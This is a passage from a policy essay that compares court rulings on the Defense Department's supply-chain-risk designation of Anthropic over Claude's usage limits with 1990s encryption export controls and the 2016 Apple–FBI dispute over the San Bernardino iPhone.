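Katsas relied heavily on Anthropic's descriptions of its own work. The company trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document whose principles include privacy and political freedom, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. It also trains Claude not to help anyone make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were presumably among these, though they involved the commercial model.

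Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to evidence that Anthropic has no remote shut-off, the judges said the Department could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber".

This argument is better than the one about a remote shut-off because it requires neither sabotage nor secret access. An installed copy of Claude will fall behind newer models, and a military that wants the best ones must keep accepting models trained by Anthropic. Hegseth's plan to put new models into service within 30 days of their release would increase the risk because evaluators would have less time to find refusals the military doesn't want.

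However, the argument applies to every company that trains a model to refuse anything. If the Department's tests showed that a new version refused an important task, the Department could keep the old version while it asked for changes or found another supplier. That might leave it with an outdated model for several months, which is a real drawback, but not the sudden failure in battle that Michael had warned about.

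The argument also does not show that the usage policy had to be removed, because removing it would not have changed Claude's training. Someone worried about future refusals would have more reason to seek better tests, a contract term about training or a second supplier.

The two courts also treated the comment about the military operation differently. Lin looked at Anthropic's conduct and found that it had done nothing about the operation. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that a contract dispute had left the Department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed". Under that approach, an agency's doubt can support an exclusion even if the supplier never acts on its objection, so the agency's case is much easier to prove and much harder for the supplier to rebut.

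The majority was similarly deferential about alternatives. It held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" (quoted in Bot Mutiny) and did not have to examine every use of Claude by every major contractor. The majority's concern is reasonable, since the Department has many contractors and cannot easily see how each one uses Claude. But the 2018 Act requires a finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and Lin had found no sign in the record for the other designation that officials had seriously considered any.

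### The constitutional disagreement

The two courts disagreed about free speech while applying the same First Amendment, so the wording of the statutes cannot explain that disagreement. The majority in Washington agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin found that this refusal could not explain the government's actions.

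The courts differed partly because Lin was reviewing more of the government's actions. Her case included Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the government conceded that the ban had no basis in the statute. These make a punitive motive easier to see. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 Act, which looks much more like a customer protecting its own systems. Still, the same official made both designations in the same week, and a motive for one is at least some evidence about the other.

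The two courts also disagreed about notice. Lin saw no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could reply, but the majority in Washington accepted that the Department had to move quickly. The majority added that any mistake was harmless, because the Department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response and refused on 3 June to change its decision. Anthropic did eventually get a hearing, but by then Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final", so an earlier hearing might have been more useful.

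### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing, Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice, Axios reported. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it. The 2018 Act lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so in her view it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. According to Bot Mutiny, she concluded that the Act does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

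Judges often read a general word at the end of a list this way, since otherwise the specific words would add little. If any deliberate change to how a product works is manipulation, Congress had little need to mention sabotage. The majority's best textual answer is that in 2018 Congress could have copied an older law about adversaries and subversion, but chose the words "any person" and "manipulate" instead. Both readings are plausible. Henderson's better fits the purpose of a supply chain security law, while the majority's gives more weight to the change in wording.

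She also warned that a company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk becoming a "national security threat" itself. A provider that fears this designation has less reason to question whether a scenario requires what the Department is asking for.

### What neither court decided

Neither court decided whether any military operation required removing Anthropic's limits. Lin did not need to, because even if such an operation existed, it would not have made Anthropic a saboteur. The D.C. Circuit did not need to either, because it asked whether the Department could reasonably regard Claude as a risk and accepted the Department's view of which contract terms were essential.

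In its order of 8 April, the court required little evidence of need. The judges cited Hegseth's January memorandum to show that the Department had "recently deemed essential" the uses Anthropic barred. But the memorandum's public text names no obstructed operation, and the document shows only what the Department wanted, which nobody disputed.

The courts came closest to testing a scenario on the last two of the four questions. The refusals the D.C. Circuit mentioned are evidence that Anthropic's training can block government work, but they do not show that its limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons blocked a military operation. Both courts also considered alternatives to excluding Anthropic. Whether an exception for missile defence would have met the Department's needs is a separate question, and answering it could not have settled either case.

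A defence ministry that cites the Washington decision as proof that it needs unrestricted AI would be overstating the decision. An AI company would also be overstating Lin's judgment if it cited it as proof that its limits are harmless, because Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully, and her judgment would stand even if the limits seriously inconvenienced the military.

### Criticism and the request for a rehearing

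The majority's broad definition has drawn the most criticism. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court and has an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers. Still, its concern is practical, because a contractor can check whether it has sabotaged a product but cannot easily tell which ordinary design choices an official might later call manipulation.

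Lin's judgment is open to criticism too. She read the officials' complaint that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military as a reference to public pressure, but it could equally have meant the refusal to change the contract. She also treated Michael's continued negotiations as a sign of pretext, but a negotiator who really was worried about a supplier might keep talking to settle the problem, and the government argued that it would have broken off talks if Anthropic's speech had been the issue. Many of her findings rest on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not answer. She was right to rely on it, but the judgment is therefore a better guide to what the government proved than to everything the Department knew.

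On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court (en banc). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition as saying that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that the Department had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with earlier rulings and with Lin's. The conflict with Lin is weaker on the statute than on the Constitution, because the majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition.

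Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought one likely here, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and a rehearing might not change the result. When he wrote, on 20 November, the petition was pending and the designation under the 2018 Act remained in force.

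## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

American officials' claims about encryption in the 1990s were checked against the facts much more closely than the Department's scenarios were in court. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Officials defended limits on exporting strong encryption by warning that it would put terrorists, kidnappers and drug cartels beyond the reach of wiretaps. The government imposed the restriction and companies wanted to remove it, the reverse of the dispute over Claude.

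### Munitions and short keys

American law treated most encryption products as munitions. A company that wanted to sell one abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which could refuse on very general grounds and take as long as it liked. No court could review a refusal. Within the United States, people could buy and sell encryption of any strength. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had ordered, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications, and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing.

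From 1992, companies could generally export mass-market software under the Commerce Department's lighter rules, without a State Department licence, if its keys were no more than 40 bits long. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. An eavesdropper who cannot find a flaw in the system has to try the keys one by one, and on average finds the right one after trying about half of them.

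In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days by trying keys on one $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 a second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion a second. The table gives the time each machine would need to try every key, assuming for simplicity that key length did not affect its speed.

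| Key length | Possible keys | Student's computer, 1996 | Foundation's machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁵ years | About 10²⁰ years |

The National Research Council's committee could find no "specific analytical basis" for the 40-bit limit, and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

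The government made exceptions for whole classes of use. Banks could use strong encryption abroad for financial transactions, and American-controlled companies could generally get licences to protect their own foreign offices. These exceptions were broad but left gaps. The committee heard that intruders broke into a multinational's customer support office in China and apparently copied computer files. The export rules had hampered the use of encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site.

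The controls also weakened security in the United States. Netscape offered a version of its web browser with 40-bit encryption for download and a version with stronger encryption on disk, and far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get.

### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In his *Prepared Statement of Robert S. Litt* (1997), a Justice Department official traced the dispute to 1992, when AT&T announced a small portable device for encrypting phone calls. The government responded in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to give callers strong encryption while keeping a spare key for the police. It worked as follows:

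1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key, and two government agencies each kept half of it.
2. When two people made a secure call, their phones agreed on a new key for that call.
3. Each phone also sent a small packet containing the chip's serial number and the call's key, which the chip had encrypted with its permanent key.
4. Police with a court order could record the call, obtain both halves of the permanent key and use it to recover the key for the call.

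This arrangement is called key escrow. Officials later preferred the term "key recovery" and were willing to let a bank or private company hold the spare keys.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the packet, so the call went through but the police could not recover its key. Few people bought Clipper phones anyway. The chair of the National Research Council's committee called Clipper "an honest attempt" to address the problem, but thought one of its main effects had been to polarise the two sides.

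The government then tried to make key recovery attractive to exporters. From the end of 1996, companies could export products with key recovery, at any key length, after a single review. They could also export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. The government also moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002).

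### Terrorists, kidnappers and drug cartels

Most of the scenarios came from Louis Freeh, the FBI director. In March 1995 he told a House committee that drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers would use telephones "with impunity" unless the country settled the encryption issue soon.

Freeh (1997), in *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh*, told senators about wiretaps that had saved lives. One let the FBI break up a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two New York tunnels while the conspirators were mixing the explosives. Another stopped two men who planned to kidnap and kill a boy. These cases are good evidence that the emergencies were real and that wiretaps could be necessary to stop them. But encryption did not obstruct either investigation, so they don't show how often it would obstruct others.

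Freeh offered less evidence on that point. He described a drug trafficker who had encrypted phone calls with a device, a child pornography case, and the spy Aldrich Ames, whose Russian handlers had told him to encrypt his files. He also cited a terrorist who had plotted to blow up 11 airliners and had kept encrypted files about the plot on a laptop, which was seized in Manila. Encryption had frustrated 5 of the FBI's court-authorised interceptions in 1995 and 12 in 1996. The problem was growing but still rare, given that American judges authorised 1,149 criminal wiretaps in 1996.

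Other officials described the problem as far worse. In a letter to Congress nine days after Freeh's testimony, the Office of the Attorney General (1997) wrote that pending bills to loosen controls on encryption would "in effect, make it impossible" for police to listen lawfully to criminals' phone calls.

The scenarios also fit the restriction poorly, because the controls applied only to exports. A kidnapper in Ohio could legally buy the strongest encryption on the market. The controls affected American criminals indirectly, by encouraging companies to sell the same weak product at home and abroad. Freeh acknowledged that the controls existed mainly for national security and foreign policy, and that the police were more worried about encryption inside the country.

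He therefore asked for more than export controls. In September 1997 law enforcement officials told a Senate panel that every encryption product sold in the United States should include a way in for the police, "like an airbag in a car" (McCullagh, 1997, *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow*). That month the House Intelligence Committee replaced the entire text of a bill meant to relax export controls. The committee's version of the *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* (1997) would have made it a crime, from February 2000, to sell encryption that did not give authorised people immediate access to the readable message, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. Congress passed neither version.

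Freeh hoped key recovery would become the standard, though he conceded that nobody expected it to stop every criminal from using other encryption. A standard might well have worked against careless criminals, but the terrorists in his scenarios had the strongest reasons to look for an alternative.

### What the secret evidence added

Defenders of the controls often said that critics would agree with them if they knew the classified information, an argument that the National Research Council's committee called "a common refrain". *The Fix is In* (1997), a hostile post to an internet mailing list, said that Freeh was about to give members of Congress a classified briefing to win their support, but this claim is hearsay.

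The case for secrecy was respectable. Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, wrote in 1982 that the reasons for protecting information were often more sensitive than the information itself. In 1986, for example, the press reported that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin disco, and Libya changed its codes and bought advanced equipment from a Swiss firm.

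Congress ordered the National Security Agency to cooperate with the National Research Council's committee. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members, including a retired National Security Agency official and a former attorney general, obtained security clearances and heard classified briefings. These members concluded that people could reasonably debate encryption policy without the classified material. They said it mattered to officials "who need to decide tomorrow what to do in a specific case", but not to the general direction of policy. For example, the briefings covered what particular countries' intelligence services were doing, but the policy debate required knowing only that some countries would be friendly and others would not.

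The committee admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld information. It thought this unlikely because some members had long experience of the agencies' secret work and heard nothing that contradicted that experience. The agencies also had every reason to present their best evidence. This reasoning is persuasive, although the Department of Defense helped pay for the study and had an interest in the outcome.

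The National Research Council recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States. The House Intelligence Committee, which also handles secrets routinely, later reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Since both groups had access to classified information, their disagreement suggests that the secrets did not settle the question.

### Whether adversaries could buy encryption elsewhere

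Export controls can keep a product from an adversary only if nobody else supplies it. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting encryption products in 1993 and had found 1,181 worldwide by March 1996. Critics of the controls often cited this count.

The National Research Council's committee found that the count was weaker evidence than it seemed. The company had brochures for the products but copies of fewer than a tenth of them. Some of the foreign products were poor. The manual for one British product allowed single-character keys, which anyone could guess immediately. A study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had also found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from a foreign manufacturer. Most people wanted encryption inside a program they already used, and American companies dominated the market for such programs.

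The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, but that major powers already had their own systems, some of them practically unbreakable. It recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them.

By 1999 the case for the controls was weaker. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than 56-bit encryption. The researchers judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average, and described a German company, Brokat, that had won half of Europe's internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than American browsers could. An industry group that opposed the controls helped pay for the survey, and most of the new information came from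 web searches rather than tests of the products. But even if half of the 167 were badly made, a determined buyer would still have had more than 80 to choose from. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) similarly found that two-thirds of 619 sellers were based outside the United States.

Software could also leave the country without being sold. The export rules did not cover printed books, so volunteers scanned a book containing the source code for Pretty Good Privacy, a free program with 128-bit keys, and posted the code on a server in Norway.

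### Counting criminal cases

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had been Clipper's best-known academic defender, and William Baugh, a former FBI official, asked investigators how encryption had affected their cases. They emailed a questionnaire to specialists in computer crime, collected figures from the FBI and spoke to police in several countries. Their *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1997) says they had not tried to survey every agency and had no data on national security cases, which were classified.

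They heard of a few investigations that encryption had derailed, including investigations of two intellectual property thefts and one counterfeiting case. They also cited an 11-year-old boy who had killed himself after a man molested him. For more than a year and a half, the police had been unable to read the boy's electronic organiser, which might have identified the man.

Most of the investigations Denning and Baugh heard about had succeeded despite the encryption. Police persuaded the suspect to give up the key, found it on a disk, guessed the password or used other evidence. The successes included two of Freeh's examples, the cases of Ames and Ramzi Yousef, the airliner plotter. Investigators got into both men's encrypted files, and Denning and Baugh thought prosecutors could have convicted Yousef without his. Breaking encryption could still take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands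 of dollars, and a long delay can be disastrous if the files describe a planned attack.

Denning and Baugh estimated that encryption came up in 250 to 500 computer investigations a year in the United States, and that the number was growing by 50% to 100% annually. They still considered encryption a potentially serious threat to law enforcement. They said much would depend on what companies built into popular software, because many criminals would use whatever came with the computer. They urged the government to record, for every case, whether and how investigators had broken the encryption, and whether the investigation had succeeded anyway.

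### The machine that broke DES

The most important 56-bit system was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had approved in the 1970s and banks used widely. The National Research Council's committee wanted companies to be able to export DES easily. The committee expected it to be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organisations could search through all its keys.

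In 1997 thousands of volunteers linked their computers over the internet and took months to find one DES key. Officials cited this effort to Congress as proof that police could not break such encryption when they needed to. In July 1998 a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had built for less than $250,000 found a key in 56 hours. A drug cartel or a small country's intelligence service could easily have afforded such a machine.

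The machine discredited the committee's forecast after only two years, and showed that the 56-bit products the government let companies export protected poorly against a serious attacker. It also weakened officials' claim that the police could do nothing about DES. But 56 hours is a long time in a kidnapping, and the next call might use a new key. The machine was useless against 128-bit encryption, so Freeh's concern about longer keys was technically sound.

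### The new rules and the wiretap reports

In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that companies could export encryption with keys of almost any length, without key recovery. Industry and privacy groups had been lobbying hard, and five House committees had taken up a bill to free encryption exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. That May, a federal appeals panel had ruled that the limits on exporting encryption source code violated free speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion.

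The new rules took effect in January 2000. The government kept the power to review products before sale, collected reports on exports, and still required licences for some sales to foreign governments and armies, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The rules were close to the partial relaxation the National Research Council had recommended, but went much further on key length.

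A month later Freeh told senators that the FBI had been unable to overcome encryption in 53 cases the previous year, according to The Register's *Crypto must be controlled* (2000). Starting in 2000, the law required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to report how many criminal wiretaps encountered encryption and how often it prevented police from reading or hearing the messages. The counts for four years show that the problem developed slowly.

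| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Could not be deciphered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 |
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | At least 4 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

Jurisdictions reported no wiretaps defeated by encryption for 2000, which does not necessarily contradict Freeh's 53 cases, since those seem to have involved stored files. But the main scenario was about wiretaps, and no jurisdiction reported that encryption had defeated one until more than a decade after the government relaxed the controls. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded the first four failures in its report for 2012.

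Blaze found the low figures puzzling because so much ordinary equipment had built-in encryption by 2010. The figures were low partly because a mobile phone typically encrypted a call only as far as the phone company's network, where the company could give the police an unencrypted recording.

The counts also leave out intelligence wiretaps and files on seized computers. A Federal Judicial Center study quoted in Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping* found that potentially every county prosecutor interpreted the reporting form differently. Agents may also avoid wiretaps that they expect to fail, and wiretaps that nobody attempts are very hard to count. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) pointed out that state cases involving encryption had fallen from 22 to 7 in a year. An FBI spokesman replied, probably correctly, that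 agents "do not waste their time on fruitless endeavors" (The Washington Times, 2016).

### The harm that came later

The officials' best evidence comes from 2025, when police were unable to decipher messages in 28% of the wiretaps that judges authorised, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Freeh was right about the direction of change, though badly wrong about its speed. The main reason police could not read the messages is probably the one Denning and Baugh had predicted. During the 2010s popular messaging apps began to encrypt everything by default, with keys that only the sender and the recipient held, so criminals no longer needed skill or foresight to encrypt their messages.

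Many of these investigations may still have succeeded. Police can learn a lot from who contacted whom, and a suspect who uses an encrypted app may also make ordinary calls. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, 3% more than the year before, although the number of wiretaps fell by 24%. The reports do not include the number of crimes police failed to solve or prevent because they could not read a message.

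It is also unclear whether the policies of the 1990s would have prevented the later harm. Export controls would have done little to restrict an app that an American company sold to Americans. Compulsory key recovery would have given police access to many more messages, but it would also have created stores of keys that spies and thieves could steal. Careful criminals could have avoided it by using foreign or free software.

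The controls also caused harm years later. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still supported the weak keys that companies had added to satisfy the export rules. An attacker could trick a modern browser into using one of these keys and then break the key.

The controls may have helped most in gathering foreign intelligence, a benefit that none of the public counts measures. If they delayed strong encryption abroad by even a few years, the National Security Agency could have read a great deal in that time. The National Research Council partly accepted this argument and wanted to keep some controls to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

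### Differences from the dispute over military AI

The export rules were laws that bound every American seller, while Anthropic's usage policy was only a contract term. A government that restricts what everyone may sell should have to justify the restriction with evidence, but a customer who prefers a supplier with fewer conditions does not have to justify that preference. However, the Department went beyond preferring another supplier when it used its legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

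Foreign encryption products were a reason to lift the export controls because they made the controls less effective. In the dispute over Claude, other suppliers would be a reason to keep Anthropic's limits, because they would make the limits less of a burden on the Department. Alternatives to American encryption products were also much easier to find than alternatives to Claude, because volunteers could carry a strong encryption program abroad in a book.

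Judges authorise each criminal wiretap, so outsiders could count them and ask how many had failed. Nobody outside the Department keeps a comparable record of operations that a usage policy has obstructed. Even a reliable count might reassure people too soon. In 2000 the count of wiretaps defeated by encryption was zero. A count of past operations would also miss Michael's main worry, which was about weapons that the Department had not yet built.

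## Apple, the FBI and the locked phones

In 2016 a dispute over one iPhone revived the argument about police access to encrypted data. On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people and wounded about 20 in San Bernardino, California. Both died later that day in a shoot-out with police. The next day agents seized Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C. They had a warrant to search it and the consent of its owner, the county health department, but not the passcode.

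On 16 February the government asked a federal court to make Apple help. The case resembles the dispute over Claude more than the export controls do, because a company had set the limit and a government agency wanted it lifted to deal with a threat. But Anthropic's usage policy was only a contract term, whereas the iPhone's protections worked automatically, and nobody disputed that they were blocking the search.

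### The software the FBI wanted

An iPhone 5C encrypts its files using both the user's passcode and a long secret number that the manufacturer builds into the phone. An investigator who copies the encrypted files to a faster computer does not have that number, so the FBI planned to try passcodes on the phone itself. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) described three features that made this slow or dangerous:

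- After ten wrong guesses in a row, the phone could permanently erase the material it needed to decrypt its files. The county said it had given Farook the phone with this setting on.
- From the fifth wrong guess, the phone imposed delays, which rose from one minute to an hour after the ninth.
- Somebody had to type each guess on the screen.

Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the US District Court for the Central District of California signed the government's draft order the same day. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required Apple to provide software that would disable the erase function, accept passcode guesses electronically and add no delay beyond what the hardware imposed. Apple would code the software to run only on Farook's phone. It could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI sent guesses remotely.

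According to Apple's security guide, the hardware took about 80 milliseconds to check each guess. The table shows how much difference the software would have made. The figures for the unmodified phone are based on an hour's delay for every guess and leave out the erase function.

| Numeric passcode | Possible codes | Time to try all, with delays | Time to try all, with the FBI's software |
|---|---|---|---|
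| 4 digits | 10,000 | About 14 months | About 13 minutes |
| 6 digits | 1,000,000 | About 114 years | About 22 hours |

With the erase function on, the FBI would have had ten guesses. Against a random four-digit code, that is one chance in a thousand.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision about a telephone company, the court had to consider how closely Apple was connected to the case, how much the order would burden it and whether its help was necessary. The FBI's dependence on Apple was therefore part of the legal argument for the order. FBI agent Christopher Pluhar swore that he had consulted Apple and the bureau's technical experts and found no other feasible method. Pym signed the order before anyone had challenged Pluhar's account, though she gave Apple five business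 days to object.

### What investigators hoped to find

The government wanted to know whom the couple had contacted, where they had travelled and whether anyone had helped them. It had some reason to think the phone held this information. The last backup to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, was made on 19 October, more than six weeks before the attack. Earlier backups had been almost weekly, so Pluhar suspected that Farook had turned them off. Telephone records also showed that Farook had used the phone to communicate with Malik between July and November.

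Other facts in the same application made it less likely that the phone held important evidence. Farook had signed a policy allowing his employer to search it at any time. He had also destroyed two other mobile devices, which ended up in a dumpster behind his home, but left this one intact. He probably destroyed the devices that worried him most. James Comey, then the FBI's director, acknowledged in a public letter that month that the phone might or might not hold a clue to finding more terrorists.

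In a brief filed in early March, Michael Ramos, the county's district attorney, suggested that Farook might have used the phone to introduce a "lying dormant cyber pathogen" that endangered the county's infrastructure. Computer security specialists do not use this term, and Ramos offered no evidence of an infection. He told the Associated Press that he did not know whether Farook had hacked the county's systems, and that examining the phone would settle the question.

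A county employee could conceivably have planted malicious software on his employer's network, but it would have been on the county's own computers, which technicians could search without Apple's help. If officials seriously feared an attack on those computers, they had good reason to search them in December instead of waiting three months to unlock a phone.

After the FBI got into the phone, it found only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018). The search was still reasonable, because agents could not have known in advance what the phone held, and finding nothing about the plot made an unknown accomplice somewhat less likely. The prosecutors had written only that they were acting "in the hopes of" gaining crucial evidence. Ramos had much less basis for suggesting that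 the phone might hold a cyber pathogen, and nobody reported finding one.

### Whether the FBI needed Apple

In its application, the government said Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help complete the search. Only Apple could supply the software the FBI wanted, because an iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's digital signature, a code that nobody else can produce. But someone else might still get the FBI into the phone by finding a flaw that made the signature unnecessary.

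On 21 March, a day before the scheduled hearing, the government told the US District Court for the Central District of California that an outside party had demonstrated a possible method. A week later the government reported success, and the court's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled Apple's obligation to help. The court never ruled on Apple's objections.

Amy Hess, a senior FBI official who had testified to Congress about the phone, worried that colleagues had known of a way into it and kept quiet to win a ruling against Apple. The Justice Department's inspector general examined her concerns and, in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), found no evidence of such concealment. The FBI had no way into the phone when Comey testified or when prosecutors first went to court, so their statements were accurate at the time.

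However, the FBI had searched poorly for an alternative. The Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, which usually handled evidence for criminal cases, led the search. Another unit in the same division, the Remote Operations Unit, worked with classified techniques and had its own outside suppliers. The investigators reconstructed what happened:

1. A senior engineer in the cryptographic unit asked contacts informally for help, and nobody documented the conversations. The unit's chief asked whether the engineer had checked with "everybody" but did not find out who that included.
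2. The unit asked its partners what they already had, without asking them to approach their suppliers. It also stressed that the evidence might be for a criminal case, which could have led people to leave out classified methods.
3. The head of the Remote Operations Unit believed that a long-standing policy kept his unit's techniques out of criminal cases. He said he began contacting suppliers only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, at which another manager asked for "any kind of solution".
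4. He knew that one supplier had completed almost 90% of a method for this model and operating system. He asked it to make the rest a priority.
5. On 16 February, five days after the meeting, prosecutors told the court that the FBI could not search the phone without Apple.
6. The supplier came forward with a possible solution on 16 March and demonstrated it to FBI leaders four days later.

The FBI disputed part of this account. It told the inspector general that, according to the supplier's representative, the company had developed the method on its own and then contacted the bureau. The investigators pointed out that testimony from three FBI managers supported the claim that the bureau had asked the company for help.

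Both accounts weaken the claim that the FBI needed Apple. If the supplier had to be asked, the FBI could have asked earlier and might have opened the phone before prosecutors went to court. If the supplier was going to finish anyway, the FBI only needed to wait another month. In February nobody could be certain that the last 10% would work, and the government might reasonably have pursued both routes. But as the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded, FBI leaders and prosecutors should have known about the supplier when they decided whether to take Apple to court.

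The head of the cryptographic unit was frustrated when the supplier succeeded, because the case against Apple could no longer go forward. He asked a colleague, "Why did you do that for?" The investigators found that he may not have been interested in researching every possible solution. Hess described the phone as the "poster child" for the FBI's wider difficulty with encryption. An agency that wants a legal precedent has less reason to look for an alternative that would end its case.

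The FBI also had no written rules on what its staff had to check before swearing that it lacked a capability. It accepted the inspector general's recommendation to improve coordination and said it had changed the leadership of the units involved.

Investigators had missed an easier way to get the phone's data soon after the attack. At the FBI's request, the county reset the password of the phone's iCloud account. Without the reset, the phone might have made a new backup when connected to a familiar Wi-Fi network, and Apple could have handed that over. Comey told Congress in March 2016 that the reset had been a mistake. But the phone might not have backed up if Farook had turned the feature off, and a backup would not have contained everything on the phone.

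*The Bumpy Road Towards iPhone 5c NAND Mirroring* (2016), by Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge, later described a cheap way around the limit on guesses. Skorobogatov removed an iPhone 5C's memory chip and copied its contents. After several wrong guesses he restored the copy, which reset the phone's count, and started again. He estimated that this could find a four-digit code in less than two days. Comey had said in March that the approach did not work. Skorobogatov's work shows that a skilled outsider could solve the problem without Apple, but he published it six months after the FBI opened Farook's phone, so it does not show that agents could have used his exact method in December.

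### Apple's claim about a master key

Apple also made strong claims. Its *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) described the software as a backdoor that, in the wrong hands, could unlock any iPhone in someone's physical possession, and compared it to a master key for "hundreds of millions of locks".

This was an exaggeration, because the order allowed Apple to tie the software to one phone. Princeton CITP's *Apple, the FBI, and the San Bernadino iPhone* (2016) explained that Apple could make the software check the phone's serial number, so that it would not be "a general-purpose skeleton key". A thief could not change the serial number in the software without invalidating Apple's signature.

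Apple had a stronger argument when it warned that the technique could be used again. After writing the software once, its engineers could adapt it for another phone by changing the identifier and signing the new version. Prosecutors replied that Apple could destroy the software after using it, according to TechRadar's *DOJ*, but another court could order Apple to make it again. If Apple had to do this regularly, more employees would handle software that defeated Apple's security, and criminals or foreign spies would have more opportunities to steal it or bribe someone to sign a copy.

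The danger therefore depended largely on how many orders would follow. The government said it wanted help with "the SUBJECT DEVICE only", which accurately described the order. But Apple's motion to cancel the order, quoted in Good Morning America's *Apple Files to Vacate Court Order in San Bernardino iPhone Case* (2016), said this was "not a case about one isolated iPhone". AppleInsider's *Apple rails against FBI demands for 'GovtOS'* reported that Apple cited at least nine other cases in which the FBI had used the All Writs Act to seek access to Apple devices. Comey acknowledged to Congress that a ruling could set a precedent. Local prosecutors were waiting too, including the Manhattan district attorney, whose office had more than 150 locked devices.

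One of the other cases, in New York, concerned a drug dealer's iPhone. A magistrate judge refused to order Apple's help in late February, and the government asked a higher judge to reconsider. In April, somebody supplied the passcode and the government withdrew its request (Parker, 2018, *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*). The government had told two courts that it needed Apple's help and then opened both phones without it. The New York case also supports Apple's prediction that prosecutors would not stop at one phone.

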